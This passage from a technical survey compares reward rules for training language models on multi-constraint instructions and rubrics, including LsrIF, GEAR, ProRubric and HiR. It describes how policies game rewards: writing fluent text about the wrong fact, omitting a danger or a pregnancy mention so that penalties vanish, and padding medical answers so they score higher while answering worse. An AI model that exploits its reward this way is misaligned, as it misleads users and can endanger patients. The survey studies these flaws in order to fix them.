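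| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choice and explanation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Choice and email | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Explanation and email | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Choice only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Email only | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The decay also changes how much each improvement raises the expected reward. Suppose the policy chooses the right quote with probability 0.2 and passes each of the later checks with probability 0.9, whatever it chose. Under the average, a small increase in the probability of passing any step raises the expected reward by a third of that increase. At λ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.63 for choosing the quote and only 0.19 for the email. Training therefore puts the most pressure on choosing the quote, which the other steps depend on and the policy usually gets wrong.

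At λ = 0, the same two figures are 0.90 and 0.06. The first step matters even more, but the policy learns very little about the email until it can choose the quote. The usual drawback of a strict gate is that the policy learns nothing from a group with no right choice, so a developer might prefer a partial discount. *LsrIF* reports that a value of 0.5 kept training stable, while smaller values suppressed the reward too much.

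### When failing the first step still pays

The table has a tie in it. At λ = 0.5, the response that explains and accepts the wrong quote earns 0.33, the same as the response that only chooses the right one. This follows from the formula. In a sequence of m steps, a response that fails the first and passes the rest has one failure before each of the other m − 1 steps, so it earns

λ(m − 1) / m

A response that passes only the first step earns 1/m. The two are equal when

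λ = 1 / (m − 1)

With three steps, passing only the first earns the same reward as failing only the first when λ is 0.5. Three is also the average number of constraints per sequence in the training data for *LsrIF*. In longer sequences, a λ of 0.5 gives the higher reward to the response that fails only the first step. With five steps, that response earns 0.4, compared with 0.2 for passing only the first step and 0.4 for passing only the first two. A developer who wanted the first step to outweigh all the later ones would need a λ below 0.25 for five steps, and a smaller one for longer sequences.

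Whether this is a flaw depends on the instruction. Generous credit for the later steps is sensible when they don't really need the first, as with the date of the *Mona Lisa*. But when they are useless without it, as with the builders' quotes, the policy can still earn a good reward by writing fluent text about the wrong thing. *LsrIF* applies the same λ to both kinds of sequence.

The decay also makes the reward more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails the first step of a perfect three-step response, the average falls from 1 to 0.67, but the *LsrIF* reward falls to 0.33.

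*StructRL* (2026), a method for training robots on long tasks, uses a stricter rule. It rewards a subtask only if the robot has already finished every subtask it depends on. It also rewards each subtask only once, so the robot can't collect the same reward repeatedly, and it adds a fixed reward for finishing the whole task. Under such a rule, the agent that flipped a Lego brick to collect the lifting reward would have received nothing for the flip if grasping the brick was a listed prerequisite and the system could detect that the grasp never happened.

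### Nested instructions

A nested instruction forms a tree. Its leaves are the individual constraints, and each branching point groups the parts below it in parallel, in sequence or under a condition. A program computes the reward from the leaves upward, applying the rule for each type of grouping to the results from the level below.

Combining the examples from ComplexBench gives an instruction with three parallel parts: "Introduce the painting, giving first its year, then its background, then its impact. Write in English if it shows an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. Stay within 100 words." Suppose a response about the *Mona Lisa* gives the right year, gets the background and impact wrong, is in Chinese and runs to 140 words. The sequence earns 1/3, or 0.33, because only its first step passes. The condition earns 1, because the Chinese branch applies and the response satisfies it. The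 word limit earns 0. The reward is the average of the three parts:

(0.33 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.44

A flat average over all six constraints, including the inactive English branch, is 2/6, or 0.33. Without that branch, it is 2/5, or 0.40.

The tree gives this response a higher reward than either flat average because it counts the whole sequence as one part out of three. The choice of language is therefore worth 1/3 of the total, while the year, the background and the impact share 1/3 between them. This can make compensation worse. Consider two more responses:

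- Response A gets all three facts right, but it is in English and too long. The tree gives it 0.33, and the flat average over active constraints gives it 0.60.
- Response B gets all three facts wrong, but it is in Chinese and within the limit. The tree gives it 0.67, and the flat average gives it 0.40.

The tree scores B above A, although B gives the user no true information about the painting. Weighting each part by the number of active constraints it contains would put A ahead again, 0.60 to 0.40, while keeping the decay and the choice of branch.

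### What LsrIF's experiments found

The team took instructions from four public collections and had GPT-4.1 add constraints. This produced 17,510 parallel instructions, 10,435 sequences and 10,574 conditional instructions, all with a single level of structure. Programs check the hard constraints, and a 7-billion-parameter classifier, which the team trained using Ren and colleagues' method, checks the soft ones. The paper lists all 25 types of constraint in the sequences and conditions as soft, so the new rules seem to rely almost entirely on the classifier.

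The team trained six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using five responses per prompt. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. CFBench is a benchmark of 1,000 instructions from realistic settings. The IFEval and CFBench scores are the share of instructions for which the response satisfied every constraint.

| Model | IFEval | CFBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
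| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6 → 68.8 | 22 → 28 | 45.9 → 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 → 79.7 | 47 → 54 | 66.1 → 70.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.5 | 36 → 47 | 55.2 → 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 → 81.5 | 34 → 40 | 63.6 → 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 → 90.2 | 66 → 68 | 78.5 → 79.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 → 82.1 | 55 → 60 | 72.7 → 75.5 |

Every score rose, and the models also improved on most of the other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and logic. Fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4.1 was less reliable, and lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 87.8 to 80.6. The ComplexBench figures can't be compared with RAIF's, because the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 66.1 in these results and 74.5 in RAIF's.

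All six models gained more on IFEval than on ComplexBench. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks count success differently, but one would expect the opposite if the rules for steps and branches produced most of the gains. IFEval's constraints all apply at once, with no sequences or conditions, and *LsrIF* uses the plain average for such constraints.

The best evidence on the rules themselves comes from a run with Distill-Qwen-7B that used the same data but averaged all the constraints.

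| Training | IFEval | CFBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36 | 53.4 |
| Plain average | 68.6 | 42 | 52.4 |
| Structured reward | 71.5 | 47 | 55.1 |

The plain average achieved about 70% of the gain on IFEval and a little over half of the gain on CFBench, so most of the improvement came from training on constraints rather than from the structure of the reward. The structured reward added 2.9 points on IFEval, or about 16 of its 541 prompts. A second run could change that gain noticeably, though the structured reward also did better on the other two benchmarks. A comparison on ComplexBench would be a more direct test, because it is the benchmark that scores steps and branches.

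Removing the sequences from the training data also lowered the IFEval score, to 69.9, and removing the conditional instructions lowered it to 69.7. IFEval contains neither, so the drops may come from having less data or less variety.

Although the training data had only one level of structure, the trained models kept some of their advantage over untrained ones on ComplexBench instructions that mixed conditions and sequences two or three levels deep. *ImpRIF* (2026) turns each instruction into a graph that a program can verify and trains models to reason along it. Its models did substantially better on five benchmarks, but, as with *LsrIF*, a comparison with untrained models can't show how much of the improvement came from the structure.

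*LsrIF* examines the trained models' internals for signs that they learned to use the structure of an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the influence of connecting words such as "first", "then" and "else" more than that of other words. This fits the idea that the model learned to follow structure. In two other models, training raised the influence of nearly every word in the prompt, including prepositions, which could happen with any training that makes a model read its instructions more closely.

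These gains are all on benchmarks. *LsrIF* does not measure reward hacking, and none of its tests counts how often a policy fails an early step but still gets credit for later ones, before or after training. Response length showed no clear trend during training, so there is no sign of the collapse to very short answers that Goldstein and colleagues saw. Rewards levelled off at about 0.6 to 0.74, well short of the maximum. The typical response therefore still fails something, and the way the reward ranks imperfect responses continues to shape what the policy learns.

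### What a policy can still exploit

*LsrIF* still averages the rewards for parallel constraints, which make up about 45% of its training instructions. Meeting an easy constraint can therefore still make up for failing a hard one, as in the chemical plant note that named the wrong risk. The same is true of parallel parts in a sequence or a branch.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, instead score an instruction by its lowest-scoring constraint, because they regard a response that completely violates one constraint as a failure even if it satisfies most of the others. Under their rule, the response about the *Mona Lisa* that scored 0.44 would score 0. Their method changes the prompt and involves no training, so frequent zeros do no harm.

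Their work also shows a relation between constraints that rules for steps and branches miss. "Be concise" and "explain in detail" are parallel, and neither is a step towards the other, but satisfying one makes the other harder. Zhao and colleagues estimate this effect by sampling 11 responses and computing

(average score on j − average score on j when i is satisfied) / average score on j

for each pair of constraints i and j. If detail scores 0.8 on average but only 0.5 in the concise responses, the result is 0.375. Above 0.3, they treat the pair as conflicting and add an instruction that helps the model satisfy both, such as using bullet points for the key details. Their full method reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting. A reward that averages the two constraints does nothing about the conflict, and a policy can settle for whichever is easier.

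Conditions leave other openings. The weaknesses below follow from the rules, but the *LsrIF* experiments don't test whether policies exploit them.

A policy can earn full credit by satisfying every branch at once. If the instruction is to explain any code in a text and otherwise to summarise it, a response that does both earns full credit whether or not the text contains code, so the policy never has to check. The flat average was worse, because it gave a higher reward for doing both than for following the instruction. The branch rule rewards the two equally, so it doesn't discourage doing both. ComplexBench guards against this with a separate question about whether the response took the right branch, and a training reward could include the same question.

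The policy may also be able to control which branch applies. Most conditions concern the input, which the policy can't change. But one instruction in the *LsrIF* paper requires a short paragraph and a checklist, with formatting that depends on whether the word "error" appears in the output. If it does, the checklist must be in lowercase. If not, the paragraph must open with a bolded main idea. The policy can get the easier format by using or avoiding that word.

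That choice is harmless, since the user presumably accepts either format. It would matter more if the condition concerned the content. Suppose a newsletter's instructions are "If the note mentions a danger, list three precautions in order of urgency. Otherwise, end on a cheerful sentence." If the policy lists the precautions correctly half the time and writes a suitable cheerful sentence 95% of the time, it earns an average of 0.45 more on this part of the reward by leaving the danger out. Every verdict would be correct, but residents would not learn about the danger.

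A developer can prevent this by making the condition depend on the article instead of the note, as in "If the article mentions a danger". The examples of deployed rules in *Test, then Route* already have conditions like this, since they depend on what the user asks for or on the size of an order. If a condition must refer to the response, the reward would need another constraint that requires the note to mention any danger in the article, and it would have to give credit for either ending only when the note meets that constraint.

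## Rewards built on prerequisites between criteria

Rubrics list criteria one after another and rarely state how they depend on each other, although some criteria deserve credit only if others hold. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find these dependencies and builds them into the reward. Its method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), beat a plain weighted sum by six to seven points out of 100 on medical, writing and legal tasks. In the same experiments, a strict gate did worse than no gate, even though gating can seem the obvious way to prevent compensation.

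### False credit

False credit propagation, as Lv and colleagues define it, happens when a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though its prerequisite isn't met. One of their examples is a criterion that rewards the use of evidence, which shouldn't add much if the response gets the facts wrong. Another is a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty. The penalty makes sense when the response gives medical advice, but a flat sum also applies it to a response that only explains how to book an appointment.

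In both cases the judge can be right on every criterion. The response did argue from evidence, and it did leave out the disclaimer. The mistake comes from adding up the verdicts, so a more accurate judge would not remove it.

False credit also differs from compensation. In the newsletter note that explained traffic noise instead of the chlorine leak, the credit for lowercase letters was genuine and compensated for a failure elsewhere, while the credit for the explanation was false because nobody had asked for an explanation of the noise.

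### How GEAR discounts a criterion

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, helps to build a graph for each prompt, using only the prompt and its rubric:

1. The model labels each criterion as a core requirement, a helpful extra, a penalty or a condition that decides whether other criteria apply.
2. A program lists the pairs that could be linked. A core requirement can support another core requirement, an extra or a penalty, but an extra can never be a prerequisite for a core requirement.
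3. The model decides whether each pair is really linked, and how strongly.
4. The program discards invalid links and breaks any loops.

There are three types of link between criteria. Each has a retention factor λ, the share of a criterion's score that remains if the criterion it depends on fails. The examples come from the instructions that Lv and colleagues gave the model.

| Link | Parent criterion | Dependent criterion | λ |
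|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0 |

The graph stays the same for every response to a prompt. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to scoring finished responses. Before seeing any response, a model turns the rubric into a small program of averages, gates and caps, so that, for example, a safety failure limits the score however good the rest of the response is. On four datasets, the resulting scores exactly matched the reference scores more often than those of an established judging method, by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points.

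During training, a judge gives each criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the criterion's description fits the response. GEAR then computes an adjusted score

qᵢ = pᵢ × the product, over all parents j, of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

If a parent certainly holds, its bracket equals 1 and nothing changes. If it certainly fails, the bracket equals λ. Criteria without parents keep the judge's score, and the calculation works down the graph from there. The reward is

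r = (w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ) / (the sum of the positive weights)

where penalties have negative weights. With every λ at 1, this is the flat sum. With every λ at 0 and yes-or-no verdicts, it is a hard gate. The decay rule in *LsrIF* also shrinks credit after a failure, but by the same factor for every step.

When a criterion has several parents, the product is an approximation because it treats them as independent of one another. On HealthBench rubrics, the reward differed from an exact calculation by only 0.004 on average.

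### Three criteria under three rules

Suppose a user asks whether a new treatment is worth trying, and the rubric refers to a clinical trial. Reporting the trial's results correctly has a weight of 4. Using those results to support the advice has a weight of 3, with correct reporting as a strong prerequisite. Explaining how uncertain the results are also has a weight of 3, but correct reporting is only a weak prerequisite for it.

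Response A misreports the trial and argues fluently from the wrong numbers. Response B reports the trial correctly but makes little argument from it. Response C does everything well, but the judge is unsure whether its numbers are right. The hard gate gives no credit for the two criteria that depend on the facts when the judge scores the facts below 0.5.

| Response | Facts | Evidence | Uncertainty | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
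|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

For A, the evidence criterion keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of its score, which leaves 0.25. The uncertainty criterion keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, which leaves 0.58. The reward is (4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.58) / 10, or 0.29.

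The flat sum ranks A above B, although A would mislead the user. The hard gate corrects that but makes a worse mistake. It ranks C, the best of the three, below B because the judge's score for C's facts fell just below the threshold. In a GRPO group of these three responses, the hard gate would make only B more probable, while GEAR would reinforce both B and C. GEAR has little margin, though, because it would also have ranked B above C if the judge had scored C's facts below about 0.43.

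### Training with the three rewards

Lv and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with rubrics from HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal case analysis). They held back 500, 100 and 50 prompts, respectively, for testing. Qwen3-8B judged responses against the criteria during training, and Qwen3-32B scored the final responses. Each figure is an average over three runs.

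| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The first four columns of scores are for Qwen2.5-7B. Its averages varied by only about half a point between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain GEAR's lead or the hard gate's deficit. A single run with a 30-billion-parameter model gave the same order (69.1, 66.7 and 75.8). The scoring procedures recommended by the benchmarks' developers also gave this order, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench.

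HealthBench's official score is a weighted sum of criteria, with no prerequisites between them. A policy trained on the flat sum therefore optimises nearly what the test measures, yet it scores lower than a policy trained with GEAR. Removing undeserved credit from the reward can't directly raise a flat test score, so GEAR must have led the policy to give better responses, perhaps by putting more pressure on getting the facts right or by making the weak training judge harder to exploit.

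Lv and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately, again with Qwen2.5-7B. When they kept the number and types of links but attached them to random criteria, the average was 65.6, slightly below the flat sum, so discounting arbitrary criteria doesn't help. With the right links but one retention factor for all of them, the average was 70.0, so most of the gain came from identifying which criteria depend on which.

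A simpler remedy would be to write the condition into the criterion, so that "uses the evidence well" becomes "reports the trial correctly and uses the evidence well". Lv and colleagues tried this with the same links and a flat sum. Averaged over both models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the rubric therefore gave a little over half of GEAR's gain. The rest may come from asking the judge about each condition once and separately, instead of asking it to decide two questions in one verdict.

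GEAR also improved three existing training methods when it replaced their way of adding up criteria. Replacing the explicit weighted sum of Gunjal and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 59.6 to 65.1. But their method scored 6.8 points below the flat sum in the table, although both add up weighted criteria, so other details of a training setup can evidently matter as much as the aggregation rule.

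### Measuring the false credit

To measure false credit, Lv and colleagues collected the links where the judge scored the dependent criterion at 0.5 or more and its parent below 0.5. Leakage is the credit or penalty that the dependent criterion still contributes on these links, as a share of the rubric's positive weight. On links where both criteria scored at least 0.5, they measured how much of the dependent criterion's score remained. This second measure is needed because a rule that cancelled every dependent score would have no leakage.

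Both measures rely on the judge's own scores, so the team repeated them on 300 cases that people had labelled before seeing any rule's results.

| Measure | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, judge's scores | 0.0922 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Leakage, human labels | 0.082 | not reported | 0.010 |
| Legitimate credit kept, judge's scores | 1 | 0.188 | 0.271 |
| Legitimate credit kept, human labels | 1 | 0.231 | 0.648 |

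The hard gate lets through no false credit by definition. GEAR let through an average of only 3.5% of the false credit in the flat sum, which is surprisingly low. Under its formula, a criterion whose only prerequisite has failed keeps at least 60% of its score on a weak link and at least 20% on a strong one. The average could be 3.5% only if most of the false credit sat behind activation links or behind several failed prerequisites at once. The paper doesn't break the figure down by type of link, and 70% of the dependent criteria have a single prerequisite. The 12% that got through on the human-labelled cases seems a safer estimate.

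A more serious worry is that, by the automatic measure, GEAR discards almost three quarters of the credit it should keep. Some of this loss is an artefact, because the measure checks one link at a time. If a criterion has two prerequisites and one has failed, the measure still counts the link to the other as satisfied, so it records a loss of legitimate credit even though GEAR is right to discount the criterion.

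On the human-labelled cases, GEAR still loses about a third of the legitimate credit. The formula lowers a criterion's score when the judge is unsure whether a parent criterion is satisfied, as well as when the parent fails. If the judge gives a parent 0.7, a criterion that strongly depends on it keeps 76% of its score, and a criterion with two such parents keeps 58%, even if both parents are in fact satisfied.

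The loss falls only on dependent criteria, so core requirements count for more in the reward. GRPO would be little affected if every response to a prompt lost a similar share of its reward instead. In the clinical trial example, raising the judge's score for A's facts by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the flat sum and 0.07 to GEAR's reward. Some of GEAR's gain may therefore come from giving core requirements more weight. Lv and colleagues didn't test this by comparing GEAR with a flat sum that puts heavier weights on those criteria.

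The leakage figures compare the results of applying three formulas to a given set of scores, so they don't show that training on the flat sum makes a policy collect more and more false credit. The closest evidence about the policies is a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, in which people preferred the GEAR-trained policy's response in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

### Why a hard gate did worse than no gate

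Lv and colleagues attribute the hard gate's poor result to noisy judges. If a judge wrongly fails a prerequisite, the gate also removes credit for every criterion that depends on it.

Their training judge was noisy. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge single criteria, Qwen3-8B reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied criteria and on failed ones) of 81.7% on the easier cases. Pan and colleagues also found that judges do worse when they assess a whole checklist in one call or answer without first writing out their reasoning. The GEAR judge assessed up to four criteria per call and gave no reasons.

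Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found the same problem when they used rubrics only for evaluation. They grouped criteria under broader headings and let the judge skip any heading that looked fine. When the judge wrongly passed a heading, it missed every violation beneath it. On responses with errors under several headings, one judge identified exactly the right violations 16.4% of the time with this shortcut, compared with 23.9% when it checked every criterion.

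However, noise can't be the whole explanation. If the judge recognises a satisfied prerequisite 82% of the time, a hard gate should keep 82% of the legitimate credit for a criterion with one prerequisite and 67% for a criterion with two. It kept 23% on the human-labelled cases. For noise alone to produce that figure, a typical criterion would need more than seven prerequisites, but the average is 1.37.

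The gate's design was probably too strict. It withheld all credit for a criterion when any prerequisite failed, even a weak one, which by definition should leave the criterion some credit. On WritingBench and PLawBench the judge also awards partial points, and the paper doesn't specify how many points count as meeting a prerequisite. If the threshold was close to full marks, the gate would have withheld credit from many decent responses.

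Lv and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate these explanations. They raised all the retention factors to the fourth power, which cuts the weak factor from 0.6 to 0.13 and the strong one from 0.2 to 0.002. The links are then almost absolute, but the rule still uses the judge's degree of confidence in each prerequisite. The average fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still above the flat sum's 66.4 and the hard gate's 64.0. Near-absolute links therefore lowered the average by about 4.6 points, and most of the remaining 4-point drop to the hard gate probably came from turning a degree of confidence into a yes or a no. This supports their explanation, but only for part of the gap.

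A model also learns little from a gate while successes are rare, so *What Broke & Why* recommends hard gates only after the model succeeds some of the time.

Hard gates have worked in other settings, where verdicts are more reliable. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems and rewarded the quality of the reasoning only if a judge found the final answer correct by comparing it with a human-written solution. Without the gate, 34% of the wrong answers received high marks for reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% with the hard gate, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate, the reverse of the order that Lv and colleagues found for hard and flat rewards. The evidence is thin, because 105 of the 151 problems went into training. On the remaining 46, the model trained with the hard gate solved only two more problems than the one with the softer gate and three more than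 the one with no gate.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained models on questions about images with a gated reward, under which a response earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. They used programs to check criteria where possible and trained the judge before using it, which raised its accuracy on single criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. Their models beat models trained on correct answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But the two rewards differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gate caused the gain.

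These results are consistent with the idea that a hard gate is worth having when the prerequisite is judged reliably. None of these studies tested this directly by keeping the gate fixed and varying only the judge's accuracy.

### Where the links go wrong

GEAR depends on a graph drawn by a fairly small model. Two people checked 180 of its links and found 91.7% of them valid, and 87.3% of the valid links had the right type. About one link in five was therefore either spurious or of the wrong type. The check did not cover links the model missed, since the two annotators looked only at links it had drawn. Where a link is missing, the false credit remains, as it would in a flat sum. The graph had no links for 21% of the WritingBench rubrics and 29% of the PLawBench ones, and for these GEAR is the same as a flat sum. Its gain on PLawBench was still the largest of the three for Qwen2.5-7B, which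 is hard to explain from the number of links alone.

Activation links can also reward a policy for leaving out information. In the pregnancy example, the parent criterion is met only if the response itself mentions the pregnancy. Suppose mentioning it earns 2 points and recommending an unsafe medicine loses 8. A response that does both gets −6. A response that recommends the medicine without mentioning the pregnancy gets 0, because the failed parent cancels the penalty. Under the flat sum, the second response would get −8 and score lower than the first. The experiments don't show whether any policy learned to do this. A developer could prevent it by making the penalty depend on what the patient wrote, the same fix that worked for the newsletter's "if the note mentions a danger".

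Prerequisite links can only reduce a criterion's contribution, which doesn't suit every relation between criteria. Suppose either of two medicines would be a good recommendation, and a criterion about explaining side effects has both as strong prerequisites. A response that rightly recommends one keeps only 20% of the credit for its explanation, because the other prerequisite is unmet. Lv and colleagues tried using only the best-supported prerequisite, which would handle this case, but it lowered the overall average from 72.6 to 68.8. The method also can't represent conflicts, such as between being concise and explaining in detail, or add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

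Scores for criteria without prerequisites still add up, so a response that misreports the trial can recover some of the lost credit with a friendly tone and a tidy layout. Li and colleagues prevent this with their anchor reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria that must all hold, so nobody has to annotate prerequisite links.

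## Requiring several criteria to hold together

GEAR needs a model to work out which criteria depend on which. A developer can skip that step by giving credit only when several criteria hold at once, since one failure then cancels the credit for the others whether or not they depend on it. The all-or-nothing reward applies this rule to the whole list, which removes compensation completely but often leaves GRPO with no signal to learn from.

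### When every response earns the same reward

With a reward of 0 or 1, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out, a group ties and teaches the policy nothing exactly when all its responses pass or all of them fail. If the policy satisfies every constraint with probability q, a group of G responses ties with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

For groups of eight, that is 66% when q is 0.05, 43% when q is 0.1 and 6% when q is 0.3.

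A good average success rate can hide the problem, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy passes half of its prompts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. It succeeds half the time overall, yet 85% of its groups tie. Ties on the easy prompts do little harm, but ties on the hard ones mean the policy learns little from the instructions it most needs to learn.

The reward also discards information in groups where the responses don't all tie. If one response in eight is perfect, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, whether they broke one constraint or all of them.

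One way to reduce ties is to make the responses more varied. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues sample each group at several temperatures, a setting that controls how readily a model departs from its most probable words. A group might contain responses sampled at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. This makes the rewards more likely to differ, but it can't produce a perfect response if the model isn't capable of one.

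*Replay Failures as Successes* changes the instruction instead. Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), takes a failed response, removes the constraints that the response broke from the instruction, and gives it full reward on the shorter instruction. For example, a newsletter note that meets every constraint except lowercase earns full reward on an instruction without the lowercase constraint. It still earns 0 on the original instruction, so the policy can learn which constraint it missed. For each instruction, HiR samples six responses and replays two failures. It favours varied failures early in training and failures that meet nearly every constraint later.

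The team compared HiR with the all-or-nothing reward and the average, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. The average beat the all-or-nothing reward in 17 of the 21 comparisons, usually by about a point. HiR beat the average in all 21, by 0.5 to 7.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B satisfied every constraint on 72.6% of IFEval prompts before training, 76.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, 77.3% with the average and 81.0% with HiR.

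Deleting a constraint is riskier when other constraints depend on it. If a note explains traffic noise instead of the chlorine leak, HiR deletes the constraint to name the most serious risk and keeps the one to explain "that risk". In the shorter instruction, "that risk" no longer refers to anything, and the note about noise would earn full reward.

### A medical model that scores higher and answers worse

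A developer can require criteria to hold together in groups, a middle option between requiring the full list and scoring each criterion alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this on medical advice and also measures the damage done by a plain sum. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, sampling eight responses for each. The reward was a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts on rubrics of roughly 30 criteria.

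The team then scored the policy in two ways, both out of 100. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation, the figure that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

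Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. Appropriateness fell early in training, dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps in a repeat of the 4-billion-parameter runs.

The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One requires an emergency referral that isn't wordy enough to distract the user from seeking care.

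The fall appeared even when two judges compared pairs of answers without seeing any criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also produced the scores above, chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

The measured drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more reliable, since its agreement with physicians' verdicts (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) was close to the average physician's (0.65). Its agreement was weakest on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 for the average physician.

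### How ProRubric groups the criteria

The team's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For example, one training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups, each weighted by the sum of its criteria's weights: recognising an emergency (59), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20).

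A group earns its weight only if all of its criteria hold. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, where complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding the behaviour it describes. If Sₖ is the product of the qᵢ in group k, and Wₖ is the group's weight, the reward is

R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

If the criteria hold independently, a criterion's rate (how fast the expected reward grows with the chance of satisfying it) is its group's share of the weight multiplied by the chance that the rest of the group holds. Suppose a criterion with a weight of 10 belongs to the emergency group in the car accident example. Under a plain sum, its rate is 10/233, or 0.04, whatever else the response contains. In the group, its rate is 59/233, or 0.25, multiplied by the chance that the rest holds. If that chance is 10%, the rate is 0.025, so an easy criterion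 in a group that the policy usually fails is worth less than under the sum. If the chance is 90%, the rate is 0.23, more than five times the rate under the sum. The policy therefore gains most by completing groups that are nearly complete.

Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that makes the group fail however good the rest of the answer is. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. These clauses can penalise mistakes that no criterion mentions.

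The formulas describe how the criteria are meant to combine, but no program multiplies the verdicts. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with the failure clause. During training, the judge reads the paragraph and returns a single yes or no. ProRubric therefore changes both the wording of the criteria and how they combine, and a fair test has to separate the two.

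### What each reward pays for

Before training any policy on the rewards, the team took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the rewards changed. The middle column shows a version that groups the original criteria without rewriting them. Changes are in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped, unchanged wording | ProRubric |
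|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under summed scoring, naming an item raises the score more than any other edit in the table, and deleting the key advice lowers it by no more than a paraphrase raises it. If the two effects add up, an answer that lost its key advice and gained one medical term would score about 6 points higher. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also penalises the needless test.

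Deleting the key advice lowers all three rewards only slightly. In the grouped versions, the untrained answers had probably already failed most of the relevant groups, so they had no credit left to lose there, as with any strict gate.

### Controls that keep the criteria fixed

To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with several alternative rewards. Every row after the first shows the average of three runs.

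| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
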